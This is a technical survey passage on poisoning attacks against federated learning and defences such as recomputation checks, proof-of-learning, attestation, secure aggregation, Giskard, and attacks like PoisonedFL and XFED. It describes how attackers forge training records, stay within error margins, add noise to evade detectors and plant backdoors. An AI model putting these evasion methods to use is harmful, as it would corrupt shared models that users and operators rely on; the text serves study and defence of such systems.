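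The server can check a client's computation by repeating it from the same model, with the same data, order and random choices, and comparing the results. To save work, it might recheck a random 5% of updates. A client that falsifies 20 updates then has a 64% chance of getting caught at least once, but a client that falsifies one has a 5% chance. Model replacement can succeed in a single round, so spot checks deter an attacker only if it has something to lose, such as an identity that is hard to replace.

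A verifier that repeats a client's computation needs the client's data. This works when the coordinator hands out public text, as it can in some open training networks, but not when the data is private messages on phones. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier scheme that repeats part of the training inside the client's own trusted hardware, so the data stays on the device.

Repeating a computation is also complicated because honest machines can get slightly different answers. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A training step sums many numbers, and different chips split up and order these sums differently. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last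 one.

A server that demands exact agreement would therefore reject honest clients. If the server instead allows a margin of error, a malicious client can make small changes within that margin, always in the same direction.

BOINC, a volunteer-computing platform from the University of California, Berkeley, avoids some of this by comparing results from similar machines. It sends the same job to computers owned by different volunteers and accepts a result when enough copies agree. For programs sensitive to rounding, it can send all copies of a job to computers with the same operating system and type of processor, so that honest results should match exactly. BOINC's developers call this homogeneous redundancy.

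Running each job on two computers takes twice the computing power, and comparing the results fails if the attacker controls both. If the attacker controls 10% of the computers and the server picks two at random, both belong to the attacker in about 1% of jobs. Comparing similar machines can increase the risk. In the earlier example, the attacker controlled 3% of all devices but 30 of the 100 old cameras, so two old cameras picked at random would both be malicious about 9% of the time. BOINC can also check computers with a good record less often, which saves work but means an attacker who behaves well at first is checked less later.

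### Proof-of-learning and refereed checks

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a trainer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of the saved copies, repeats the training steps that follow each one, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. The trainer doesn't have to wait for the verifier, which needs to repeat only part of the training run.

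The margin of error was a serious weakness. Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker could construct false records that passed the check with less work than honest training requires. They altered training examples slightly so that a single step seemed to lead from one invented copy of the model to the next. In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, published further attacks. The verifier mainly checked the largest changes to the model, so an attacker could put false steps where it was unlikely to check.

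Refereed checks rely less on a margin of error. Two trainers do the same computation and save a fingerprint of the model after every step. If their final results differ, a referee searches for the first step where the fingerprints differ, halving the range with each comparison, so 1,000 steps take about ten comparisons. The referee then repeats only that step, and can identify the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest.

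Two honest trainers' fingerprints must match exactly, because even the smallest rounding difference changes a fingerprint completely. Verde, a refereed system that Arasu Arun and colleagues described in 2025, handles this with software that fixes the order of arithmetic operations so different chips produce identical results, though this can slow training. Other recent systems keep a margin of error but set it separately for each operation, where the possible rounding error is much smaller than over a whole training run.

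All of these methods check a result against a stated dataset. A client that trains correctly on false data passes every one of them.

### Why software checks can't show that data is true

Suppose two thermometers both read 30°C, one because the room is hot and the other because someone is holding a lighter near it. The two devices store the same number, run the same program and compute the same update, so a check of only the software, the stored data and the computation must give the same result for both.

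Attestation also cannot verify that labels are correct. If a doctor marks an image of a tumour as harmless, attestation can prove that the program recorded the doctor's choice, but not that the choice was right. In the hospital experiment, the hospitals with flipped labels could have run the approved training program exactly as instructed.

Software checks can still protect data after the sensor has recorded it. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes SLAPP, a system for microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, which separates a protected part of the chip from the rest. Whenever the device takes a reading, the protected part verifies that the approved code ran and stores a fingerprint of the dataset so far. Before training, it checks that the dataset still matches the fingerprint. After training, it signs the update,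 so the server can verify each step from sensor to update without receiving the readings.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tried SLAPP on an electricity meter with 256 kilobytes of memory, which trained a small model to forecast demand. SLAPP detected changes to both the stored readings and the finished update. The checks added about 0.6 seconds to a training time of about 23 seconds, or 2.6%. But the researchers exclude attacks on the hardware or on the physical environment that the sensor measures. If the meter's owner wires an appliance to bypass the meter, SLAPP will certify a reading that is too low.

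To catch false readings, a server needs evidence from elsewhere, such as readings from neighbouring sensors or several people's labels for the same image. In a defence called FLTrust, the server scores clients' updates against a small clean dataset of its own, which lets it tolerate even a malicious majority. Tertulino and colleagues object that in healthcare the server would need representative patient data, a need collaborative learning was supposed to avoid. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on pictures of clothing, FLTrust also did less well when clients' data differed. One backdoor worked on 49.5% of triggered inputs, compared with 39.6% when clients had similar data.

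### How secure aggregation hides updates

In a common version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates, and the server learns only the sum.

Suppose three phones have updates of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The first and second phones share a mask of 7, the first and third share 4, and the second and third share 5. They send:

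- Phone 1: 0.2 + 7 + 4 = 11.2
- Phone 2: −0.1 − 7 + 5 = −2.1
- Phone 3: 0.1 − 4 − 5 = −8.9

The total is 0.2, the same as the sum of the real updates. A real system draws its masks from a range so large that a masked number reveals nothing about the update. It also needs a way to cancel the masks of phones that drop out.

A malicious phone can mask an update of −19 in the same way. The server then can't take a median of the updates, compare distances between them or build a history of each client. Sentinel also conflicts with secure aggregation, because it sends the server each client's update along with the signed log.

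Several systems try to recover some protection. *RoFL* has each client prove cryptographically that its hidden update is within a size limit. This stops an update of −19 but not a small, harmful one. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) has the server securely add up the updates from random groups of clients and apply a robust rule to the group averages. As with bucketing, one malicious client can corrupt a whole group.

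### Finding a median without seeing the updates

Touat and colleagues propose Giskard, a protocol that computes a robust result without revealing any single update. It finds an approximate median through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. In the earlier ten-client example, nine honest updates lay between 0.8 and 1.2 and the malicious one was −19. If all values must lie between −20 and 20, the protocol first counts how many updates are at most 0. Only one is, so the median must be higher. It then tests 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, halving the range each time until it narrows to about 1.0.

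Each client does the comparison on its own device and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. It splits the answer into random-looking pieces and sends them to different members of a small committee of other clients. Nobody can learn the answer from a limited number of pieces, but the committee can use all of them to check that the answer was 0 or 1 and to add up the answers. Committees pass their totals up a tree to a final committee, which publishes the count with random noise. A malicious client can therefore change each count by at most one, whatever update it claims to have.

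Adding noise to the counts instead of to each update also helps against poisoning. Noise on individual updates makes honest clients' updates differ more, so malicious ones stand out less. In one test on handwritten characters, with 11,850 clients and 24% of them malicious, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy. With the same privacy guarantee, the better of two methods that added noise on each device reached 16.0%.

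Giskard's security proof makes several assumptions about the network:

- The attacker controls less than a quarter of all clients and chooses them before the protocol starts.
- Messages between honest clients always arrive within a known time.
- Clients can verify whom they are communicating with.
- The clients form the tree of committees once and then reuse it for every round.

These assumptions don't fit a changing network of phones well. A phone that goes offline stops answering its committee, so it counts towards the quarter even if it is honest. Giskard also takes the list of clients as given. If an attacker can register enough fake clients to exceed a quarter of the list, the proof no longer applies, so an open network would still need an identity check.

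The protocol also uses a lot of data. With 10% of clients malicious, Touat and colleagues calculate that the busiest client would send and receive 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 clients and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. That is the data needed to compute the median of a single number, and the amount grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the model. At the upload speed of 1 megabyte per second that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones, sending half of the 1.99 terabytes would take more than 11 days. Giskard's closest competitor needs up to several hundred times as much data.

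The need for secrecy also restricts the choice of aggregation rule. In a test on MNIST with 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, accuracy with Giskard's median under one attack was 96% when clients' data differed moderately, but only 18% when it differed severely. Another rule, CAF, reached 97% in the severe case, but its calculations are too demanding for this kind of protocol.

### What each check leaves to the attacker

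| Check | Ability it removes | Ability it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles that test a device's resources | Creating unlimited fake clients, if the server tests everyone at once | Creating as many fake clients as the attacker's hardware can support |
| A phone number or network address for each client | Creating fake clients for free | Using one number or address for several clients |
| Identity gate with a trusted issuer | Joining without a credential | Deceiving the issuer, taking over a real participant, or misbehaving as one |
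| Attestation at start-up | Starting the device with altered software | Exploiting bugs in running software, forging reports with a stolen key, supplying false data |
| Attestation during training | Redirecting the program or replacing its results | Corrupting data before training, tampering with hardware |
| Repeating the computation | Sending a result that clearly doesn't follow from the stated data | Making changes within the margin of error, controlling every copy of a job, supplying false data |
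| Proof that links sensor readings to the update | Changing readings or updates after the sensor has recorded the data | Tampering with the sensor or its surroundings |
| Secure aggregation | Reading other clients' updates on the server | Sending a harmful update that nobody can inspect |
| Giskard | Reading other clients' updates, or changing a count by more than one per client | Shifting the median within the spread of honest updates, registering enough fake clients to exceed a quarter |

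## What should be assumed about the attacker's aims, knowledge and coordination?

Even a well-checked device leaves an attacker some freedom, and the harm that can result depends on the attacker's aims, knowledge and coordination. A designer could assume the worst case, in which the attacker may have any aim, knows the whole system, has studied the defence and coordinates all the clients it controls. A defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones, but it may reduce accuracy or reject honest devices. Assuming a weaker attacker allows a defence with less severe drawbacks, but that defence may fail if the assumption is wrong.

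### What an attacker may want

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses for attacks on machine learning. For models that make predictions, they sort attackers' goals into three groups:

- **Availability breakdown:** the attacker makes the system useless to its users, for example by lowering the model's accuracy on everything.
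- **Integrity violation:** the attacker makes the system produce the outputs they want, for example through a backdoor.
- **Privacy compromise:** the attacker learns something confidential about the training data or the model.

Model poisoning can serve either of the first two goals, but the attacker needs different resources for each. Vassilev and colleagues note that lowering a federated model's overall accuracy usually requires control of a large percentage of clients. A single client can plant a backdoor under plain averaging, but most backdoors fade if the attacker's clients stop taking part regularly. If the backdoor responds to an added feature, such as a sticker on a stop sign, the attacker also has to add that feature to the input.

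An attacker can pursue the third goal with a client that follows the training instructions and studies the models it receives. No aggregation rule can filter out this client, because its updates are the same as an honest client's.

### Free-riders and rivals

Some clients cheat because they want a reward. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the idea of a free-rider, a client with no training data that makes up updates to collect payment or the right to use the model. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) adds that a free-rider may have data but be unwilling to share its benefit, or may lack the computing power to train. NIST's index of attacks has no entry for free-riding.

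The simplest free-rider returns the model unchanged, so its update is 0. Suppose nine honest clients each send 1.0 and a free-rider sends 0. The plain average is 0.9, so the model moves in the right direction a little more slowly. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) proved in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* that training can still reach the model that the honest participants would have produced. They focused on projects where data is scarce and the finished model is valuable, so the harm is that someone gets the model without contributing to it.

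A server can easily spot a client that always returns the model unchanged, so Fraboni and colleagues also studied free-riders that disguise themselves by adding random noise. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* describes how a free-rider may also magnify its made-up update to claim a larger share of the reward. These large random updates may have the same effect on the model as sabotage, even though the free-rider only wanted money.

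Xie and colleagues expect that people would eventually abandon a model that makes too many errors, so a company with a competing product could profit from the damage itself. Other attackers need the model to make one particular error. Vassilev and colleagues describe spammers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that their later messages would get through.

### Which guarantees cover every aim?

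The guarantees behind the median, the trimmed mean and Krum allow malicious clients to send anything, so they don't depend on motive. But they limit how many clients can deviate, and free-riders count towards that limit. Suppose four honest clients send 1.0, four free-riders send 0 and two saboteurs send −19. Free-riders and saboteurs each make up less than half of the clients, but together they are six of the ten, and the median is 0, so the model stops learning. In a network that pays strangers to take part, free-riders may well outnumber saboteurs, so a designer who counts only saboteurs would underestimate the attacker share.

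The plain average works better than the median when many clients are free-riders. If six of ten clients send 0 and the other four send 1.0, the average is 0.4 and training continues at 40% of its normal speed, while the median is again 0. Neither rule stops free-riders from collecting the reward. To reward only real work, the server has to check the work, for example by repeating some of it.

These guarantees also offer little assurance about rare inputs, because they limit how far the combined update, or the model's average error, can stray. If striped cars make up one in 10,000 test pictures, a backdoor that makes the model misclassify all of them lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. An achievable error bound would easily allow that. Xie and colleagues make a similar point about availability, that a limited change in a model's parameters doesn't guarantee a limited change in its error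 rate.

A stronger guarantee covers individual predictions. FLCert, a defence that Xie and colleagues tested, trains several models on different groups of clients and has them vote on each input. Suppose each client belongs to one group, and eight of ten models label a picture correctly. An attacker who controls two clients can change at most two votes, so the correct label still wins by at least six to four. This holds whatever the two clients send and whatever the attacker is trying to do, including planting a backdoor.

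The guarantee soon stops holding as the number of attackers grows. Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients. Splitting them at random into ten groups puts about 24 fake clients in each, so the attacker can influence every vote. FLCert's error on the MNIST handwritten digits rose from 3.3% to 88.1%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

The main reason to assume an attacker who may do anything is that motives are hard to know in advance. This assumption also covers broken devices and greedy clients whose cheating damages the model by accident. Assuming only greed is most reasonable when the reward is the finished model, since a free-rider who plans to use the model has a reason not to ruin it. Checks on work and payment may then help more than a robust aggregation rule that lowers accuracy by several points. But this reasoning fails if even one participant gains more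 from a bad model than from a good one.

### Three things an attacker may know

An attacker may know the current model, the aggregation rule, or other clients' data and updates. Researchers often describe this knowledge as "white-box", "grey-box" or "black-box", but they don't all define these labels the same way. In *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, a white-box attacker can read the current round's model, and a grey-box attacker can read some version of it, possibly an old one. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data.

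A malicious phone that takes part in the current round but knows nothing about other people's messages is white-box by the first definition and grey-box by the second. An adversary model is clearer if it lists what the attacker knows.

### Why an open network can't keep its model secret

The server sends the current model to every client it selects. If anyone can join, an attacker can therefore get a copy without breaking into any system, unless the device prevents its owner from reading the model.

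Reading the model also takes far fewer clients than changing it does. If an attacker has 1,000 of a million registered clients (0.1%) and the server picks 300 at random for each round, about 26% of rounds will include at least one of the attacker's clients. Such a small group has little influence if the server limits the size of updates, but it can copy the model about once every four rounds. With 1% of clients, the attacker would see the model in about 95% of rounds.

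Some attacks need more than an occasional copy of the model. The attack by Xie and colleagues compares the models from consecutive rounds, and their default setting put an average of 24 fake clients in each round, so the attacker never missed a model. An attacker present in 26% of rounds would see both models in a given consecutive pair only about 7% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a large attacker follows every round of training, but not that an attacker with a handful of phones does.

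A closed network can make it harder for an attacker to get in. If ten hospitals train a model together, an outsider has to break into one of them, bribe an employee or pass the group's vetting. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both their attack and earlier ones are harder to carry out against a small group of verified institutions. But every hospital still receives the model, so keeping it secret from outsiders gives no protection against a hospital that turns malicious or has already been hacked.

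An open network could limit access to the model by training only inside trusted execution environments, but this would exclude many cheap devices. Google's newer system for Gboard trains on servers, so phones no longer need a copy of the model in every round. Anyone with the finished keyboard may still be able to study the model inside it.

### Does it help to hide the aggregation rule?

The rule a server uses to combine clients' updates is easier to keep secret than the model, because the server doesn't have to tell clients the rule. Keeping it secret may not help much, though, because an attacker can watch how the model responds. Xie and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the rule but can check whether the model is moving in the intended direction.

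Large models make this feedback very precise. If an attacker picks a direction at random for each of 1.4 million parameters and the updates have no effect, about half of the parameters will still move in the chosen direction. Chance alone would rarely raise that share above 50.1%, so the attacker can detect even a slight effect. The attacker can therefore tell whether the defence is blocking the updates without knowing what the defence is.

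### Other clients' data and updates

Other clients' updates are harder to obtain, because each client sends its own directly to the server. With secure aggregation, even the server can't read them. Many published attacks still assume access to some honest updates, which in practice means the attacker has to take over genuine devices.

Access to the model can partly make up for this. Xie and colleagues used a known method to reconstruct training images from the shared models of the first 40 rounds. A classifier trained only on the reconstructed digits got 90.1% of real digits right, so the reconstructions were quite realistic. They were less useful for attacking. When the server used the median, an earlier attack by Minghong Fang and colleagues raised the error on MNIST from 4.7% to 8.4% if the attacker could see all honest updates, but had no measurable effect if the attacker used reconstructed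 data instead.

Information about honest clients therefore helped that attack. But attacks with more information were not always more harmful. PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, raised the error under median aggregation to 86.5% without access to honest clients' data or the aggregation rule.

When researchers test a defence against an attacker who sees everything, the test is only as strict as the attack they use. In a proof, by contrast, an all-knowing attacker is the hardest case, and the designer doesn't have to guess what might leak. Vassilev and colleagues give worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attackers.

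For an open network, it is sensible to assume that the attacker knows the current model and the aggregation rule, since the model is freely available and the rule may be easy to work around. Assuming that the attacker also sees every honest update is more pessimistic. A designer could reasonably drop that assumption when testing a system, as long as the attacker is still allowed to estimate what honest updates look like.

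### PoisonedFL: fake clients with one plan

Clients collude when they share information or agree on what to send. This takes no extra effort if they are fake clients on one computer, since a single program writes all their updates. PoisonedFL assumes colluding fake clients. They all push the model in the same direction in every round, which keeps their effects from cancelling out across rounds, a weakness of earlier attacks.

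An attacker who changes direction between rounds undoes some of their earlier changes to the model. Suppose an attacker moves a parameter by one unit per round and reverses direction at random in 35% of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the parameter will typically be about 43 units from where it started, compared with 1,000 units if the attacker never reverses. This calculation leaves out honest clients' corrections.

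Xie and colleagues saw this effect in the attack by Minghong Fang and colleagues. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, the attack reversed only about 10% of its changes from one round to the next, and the model made many errors. Later, the attack reversed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

PoisonedFL was tested on five datasets, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round, against eight defences: Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, norm bounding, FLTrust, FLAME, FLCert and FLDetector. FLAME filters and clips updates. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, but PoisonedFL's updates are consistent by design.

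Eight defences and plain averaging were each tested on five datasets, giving 45 combinations. In 29 of them, the final model did about as well as guessing, or worse. PoisonedFL did more damage than any of the seven other attacks in 32 of the 40 combinations that had a defence, although five of those attacks had access to every honest update. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one fake client for every 20 genuine ones was enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

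### XFED: infected devices that never communicate

Collusion is harder with compromised devices. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) points out that 20% of a million phones is 200,000 phones. If these had to agree on each update, the attacker would need to keep in contact with all of them. Firewalls might detect the traffic, phones would drop out unpredictably, and the attack could fail if someone shut down the control server.

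XFED assumes malware that works alone on each device. While preparing an update, an infected device doesn't exchange information with other infected devices or with the attacker. It has access only to its own data and the shared models it has received. The malware changes the device's honest update in a harmful direction, but tries to keep it within the normal variation between clients.

These clients don't communicate, but they aren't fully independent, because they run the same code and have the same goal. Each one also starts from its own honest update, and devices with similar data produce similar honest updates. Their harmful changes can therefore align without any communication. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* uses a weaker idea of non-collusion, in which attackers have different goals or strategies, so their changes would partly cancel out.

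Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets, usually with 20% of clients malicious and similar data on every client. They mainly measured the drop in accuracy over the last tenth of training. On MNIST, where accuracy was about 95% without an attack, XFED's stronger version lowered it by about 80 points under four newer defences: clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME. The drop was smaller under older rules, at 12.2 points for the median, 12.5 for Multi-Krum and 15.2 for the trimmed mean. Under FoolsGold it was 36.1 points.

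FLTrust held up best, losing 7.4 points, but it depends on the quality of the server's own clean data. On a set of shopping records, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when that data became more skewed towards some classes. XFED defeated the four newer defences and FoolsGold on MNIST with only 5% of clients malicious.

Mouri and colleagues also simulated a network of 50,000 clients with 500 in each round, where XFED did more damage than the other attacks in almost all cases. This setting is the most like a phone network, but one of XFED's assumptions fits phones poorly. The malware estimates normal variation from how the shared model changes between rounds, and the paper describes a server that sends every model to all clients. A phone that takes part in 1% of rounds would receive about one model in 100. Infected phones could pool their copies, but that would be collusion.

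### Why the two sets of results disagree

Mouri and colleagues tested PoisonedFL and found it much weaker than Xie and colleagues did. Both groups used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy.

| Aggregation rule or defence | PoisonedFL, tested by Xie and colleagues | PoisonedFL, tested by Mouri and colleagues | XFED, tested by Mouri and colleagues |
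|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.0 | 74.0 | 55.3 |
| Median | 67.1 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.0 | 25.4 | 19.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 62.5 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| FLTrust | 71.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| FLAME | 56.0 | 4.1 | 67.5 |

The two tests agree about plain averaging but little else. Xie and colleagues used 1,440 clients with uneven data and trained on MNIST for more than 2,000 rounds. Mouri and colleagues simulated 40 institutions with similar data, a different neural network and 250 rounds. PoisonedFL's damage builds up over time, so the shorter training probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has tested each difference separately. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field routinely can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods.

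The table shows that a defence can fail badly against clients that never communicate, but not that independent clients are generally more dangerous than colluding ones. In the same experiment, PoisonedFL did more damage under the median and the trimmed mean, while XFED did more under Multi-Krum and FLAME.

### Should a designer assume collusion?

If fake clients can join, a designer should assume collusion, because it takes no extra effort. For compromised devices, Mouri and colleagues reasonably argue that constant contact is demanding and risky. But an attacker who can infect 200,000 phones can put a common plan in the malware beforehand. Removing communication from the adversary model still leaves the attacker's hardest task, which is getting control of the devices.

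Collusion is least plausible among well-guarded institutions, where an attacker would have to break into several separate networks. Even there, two hospitals with the same commercial interest could agree to cheat. A designer who assumes that institutions act alone needs a reason, such as competing interests or contracts that penalize cheating.

Colluding clients can be easier to stop than independent ones. In the hospital experiment by Tertulino and colleagues, the FoolsGold defence stopped identical fake clients but failed once each one added its own random noise. A defence built to catch identical updates may therefore miss both independent attackers and colluding ones that pretend to be independent. It is safer to assume that clients can coordinate whenever it helps them, including by agreeing to look different.

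### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

An attack is fixed if it stays the same whatever defence is used, and adaptive if the attacker changes it, either because they know the defence or because they can see that the attack is failing.

Tuning an attack to one aggregation rule can make it more harmful. Minghong Fang and colleagues tailored their attack to rules such as the trimmed mean. In MNIST tests by Mouri and colleagues, it lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 21.3 points, while XFED lowered it by 15.2. An attack that isn't tuned may still be the greater threat to a server that keeps its defence secret or changes it often.

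Xie and colleagues designed three defences against their own attack, PoisonedFL, and showed how quickly an attacker can defeat a defence by adapting. The first defence measured how often each client's changes reversed direction over recent rounds. Honest clients' changes often reverse, while PoisonedFL's never do, so the defence identified the fake clients accurately. But when the fake clients reversed about 8% of their changes at random, detection accuracy fell to zero on CIFAR-10, and the attack still ruined the model.

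The second defence looked for clients whose updates were unusually similar, and the researchers even told the server how many fake clients there were. It worked until the fake clients added enough noise of their own, after which the model's error stayed at around 90%. The third defence limited how far the finished model could be from its starting point. This reduced the error but left it high, because the limit didn't change the direction in which the attack had moved the model.

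The first two defences also need a history of each client. Behfar and Mortier calculated that phones often take part too rarely to supply one. A phone network might therefore not get even this temporary protection.

Many papers test a new defence against a list of existing attacks. For example, Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) propose *FLAegis*, which groups clients by the similarity of their updates and treats the smaller group as suspicious. They tested it against five attacks, from simple label flipping to attacks that optimise their updates to get past robust rules, and report that it did better than other defences. But an attacker who knew about FLAegis could try to blend into the larger group, and honest clients with unusual data might end up in the smaller one.

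Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it. They acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, and that many defences that look powerful soon fail against attacks their designers didn't foresee. A fixed attack is a reasonable test for faults, for careless free-riders and perhaps for malware that its author can't update. A designer who expects a determined attacker should assume that the attacker will adapt, because the attacker can keep adjusting after the defence is in place.

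Even a good adaptive test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. A mathematical guarantee holds for every update that malicious clients could send, but only while the attacker controls few enough clients.

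## How many devices should the attacker be assumed to control?

Researchers have assumed that the attacker controls anywhere from 0.01% to 50% of clients. This share is probably the most important number in an adversary model, because an attack that ruins the trained model at 20% may do almost nothing at 0.1%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker controls a high percentage of the devices in a large phone network. In the studies they reviewed, the attacker typically controlled 20–50% of a network of 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would need 250 million phones. They propose assuming that the attacker controls at most 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which in a network of Gboard's size would be one million and 100,000 phones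 respectively.

Researchers still often assume that the attacker controls a large share of devices, and the actual share is sometimes larger than the stated one. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) assumed that 20 of 50 clients were malicious and that each created five fake clients. They describe this as 40% malicious, but the attacker controls 120 of the resulting 150 clients, or 80%. In their mildest setting, described as 4% malicious, the attacker controls 12 of 60 clients, or 20%.

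### The argument from cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limits mainly on what an attack would cost. They estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, so 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million and 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion. An attacker could instead rent a botnet (a group of infected devices that one operator controls remotely) or build one by hiding malicious code in a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade antivirus software and Android's attestation service, and might also need engineers to update the malicious code whenever the app or the training task changed.

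Anyone who can do all this has more profitable options, such as password theft, bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the company that makes the app might control more than 10% of the devices, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

The limit for data poisoning is higher because the attacker doesn't have to break into the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker realistic:

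- A data poisoning attacker corrupts the data on some devices once, before training starts, and never sees the shared model.
- A model poisoning attacker controls the training software on some devices, reads the shared model whenever the server selects one of them, and adjusts the false updates throughout training.

They rule out an attacker who reads the model but only corrupts data, because anyone with that much access could write false updates directly and do more harm. They also rule out an attacker who keeps adapting the false data without seeing the model, because that attacker would have nothing to adapt it to.

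The limits are rough estimates based on surveys of federated learning and a discussion among experts at a Google workshop, not on counts of compromised phones. They also apply only if the operator already keeps out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. Their limits therefore don't apply to a network where anyone can register as many clients as they like.

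### How much damage can a tiny share do?

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the limits they proposed on datasets of handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). The table shows accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
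| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These FEMNIST figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section instead gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for model poisoning.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but this overstates its robustness to model poisoning because they report the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. They acknowledge that under plain averaging, the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one compromised client. The reported accuracy therefore depends on how long the server takes to select one.

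The FEMNIST test had 34,000 clients, about three of them compromised, and the server picked 50 per round. Each round had about a 0.5% chance of including a compromised client, so the first one would appear after about 200 rounds on average. With 300 clients per round, the chance would be about 3% and the average wait about 34 rounds. Gboard's next-word model took 3,000 rounds to train, and at that rate about 90 of them would include a compromised client. Plain averaging did well in these tests partly because the rounds were small.

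Robust rules did much better. Within the proposed limits, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. The loss usually stayed below one point even when the attacker controlled 1% of clients. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under norm bounding.

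Norm bounding also takes little compute. It measures each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. When the attacker controlled 10% of clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm bounding did, although only the trimmed mean has a proven guarantee.

Limiting how much data each client may use is another simple defence. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, each data poisoning client trained on 50,000 false examples, while an honest client had about 50 real ones. With smaller false datasets, data poisoning did little harm. The training software can enforce this limit on an attacker who only supplies false data, but an attacker who controls the software can ignore it.

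All these tests measured overall accuracy, and a backdoor may need fewer compromised clients. In the word-predictor experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 compromised clients out of 80,000 were enough for a backdoor that worked half the time. This share, 0.01%, equals the proposed limit for model poisoning.

### Fake, compromised and hybrid attackers

Mozaffari and colleagues study networks that an attacker can fill with fake clients. They accept that fake clients can't get into well-protected systems such as Gboard, but they expect weaker protection in apps built on other companies' code and in networks of cameras or routers. They compare an attacker who uses only fake clients, one who uses only compromised clients, and a hybrid attacker, who uses data from a few compromised devices to generate images for many fake clients. The attacker with only fake clients pushes the shared model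 towards a random, useless one. The other two use their real or generated data to design false updates that get past the aggregation rule.

An infected device costs $1, and one in 100 already has the training app and real data on it. A compromised client costs $100 because the attacker has to buy 100 infected devices to find one. A fake client costs $1 because the attacker can install the app on any infected device. A hybrid attacker who wants m clients, including m′ compromised ones, pays $100m′ or $m, whichever is larger.

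In one set of tests, each attacker held 30% of all clients in a network that started with 3,400 genuine ones. An attacker who adds fake clients to N genuine ones needs sN/(1 − s) fakes to reach a share s of the total, here about 1,458. An attacker who takes over existing clients needs only sN, or 1,020. The table shows the drop in accuracy on FEMNIST from each attack, in percentage points.

| Attacker | Clients | Cost | Norm bounding, limit 2 | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
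|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,458 fake | $1,458 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 1.9 |
| Hybrid | 17 compromised, 1,433 fake | $1,700 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 25.5 |
| Compromised | 1,020 compromised | $102,000 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 47.2 | 39.6 |

Multi-Krum nearly stopped the fake clients because their updates looked nothing like honest ones. It did much worse against the hybrid attacker, who could estimate what honest updates look like. The experiment even gave Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server wouldn't have.

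A hybrid attacker, who combines compromised devices with fake clients, needs very little real data. On CIFAR-10, 112 fake clients lowered accuracy under Multi-Krum by 1.3 points. One compromised device and 110 fake clients, which together cost $111, lowered it by 35.2 points. Compromising 100 real devices cost $10,000 and lowered it by 49.3 points.

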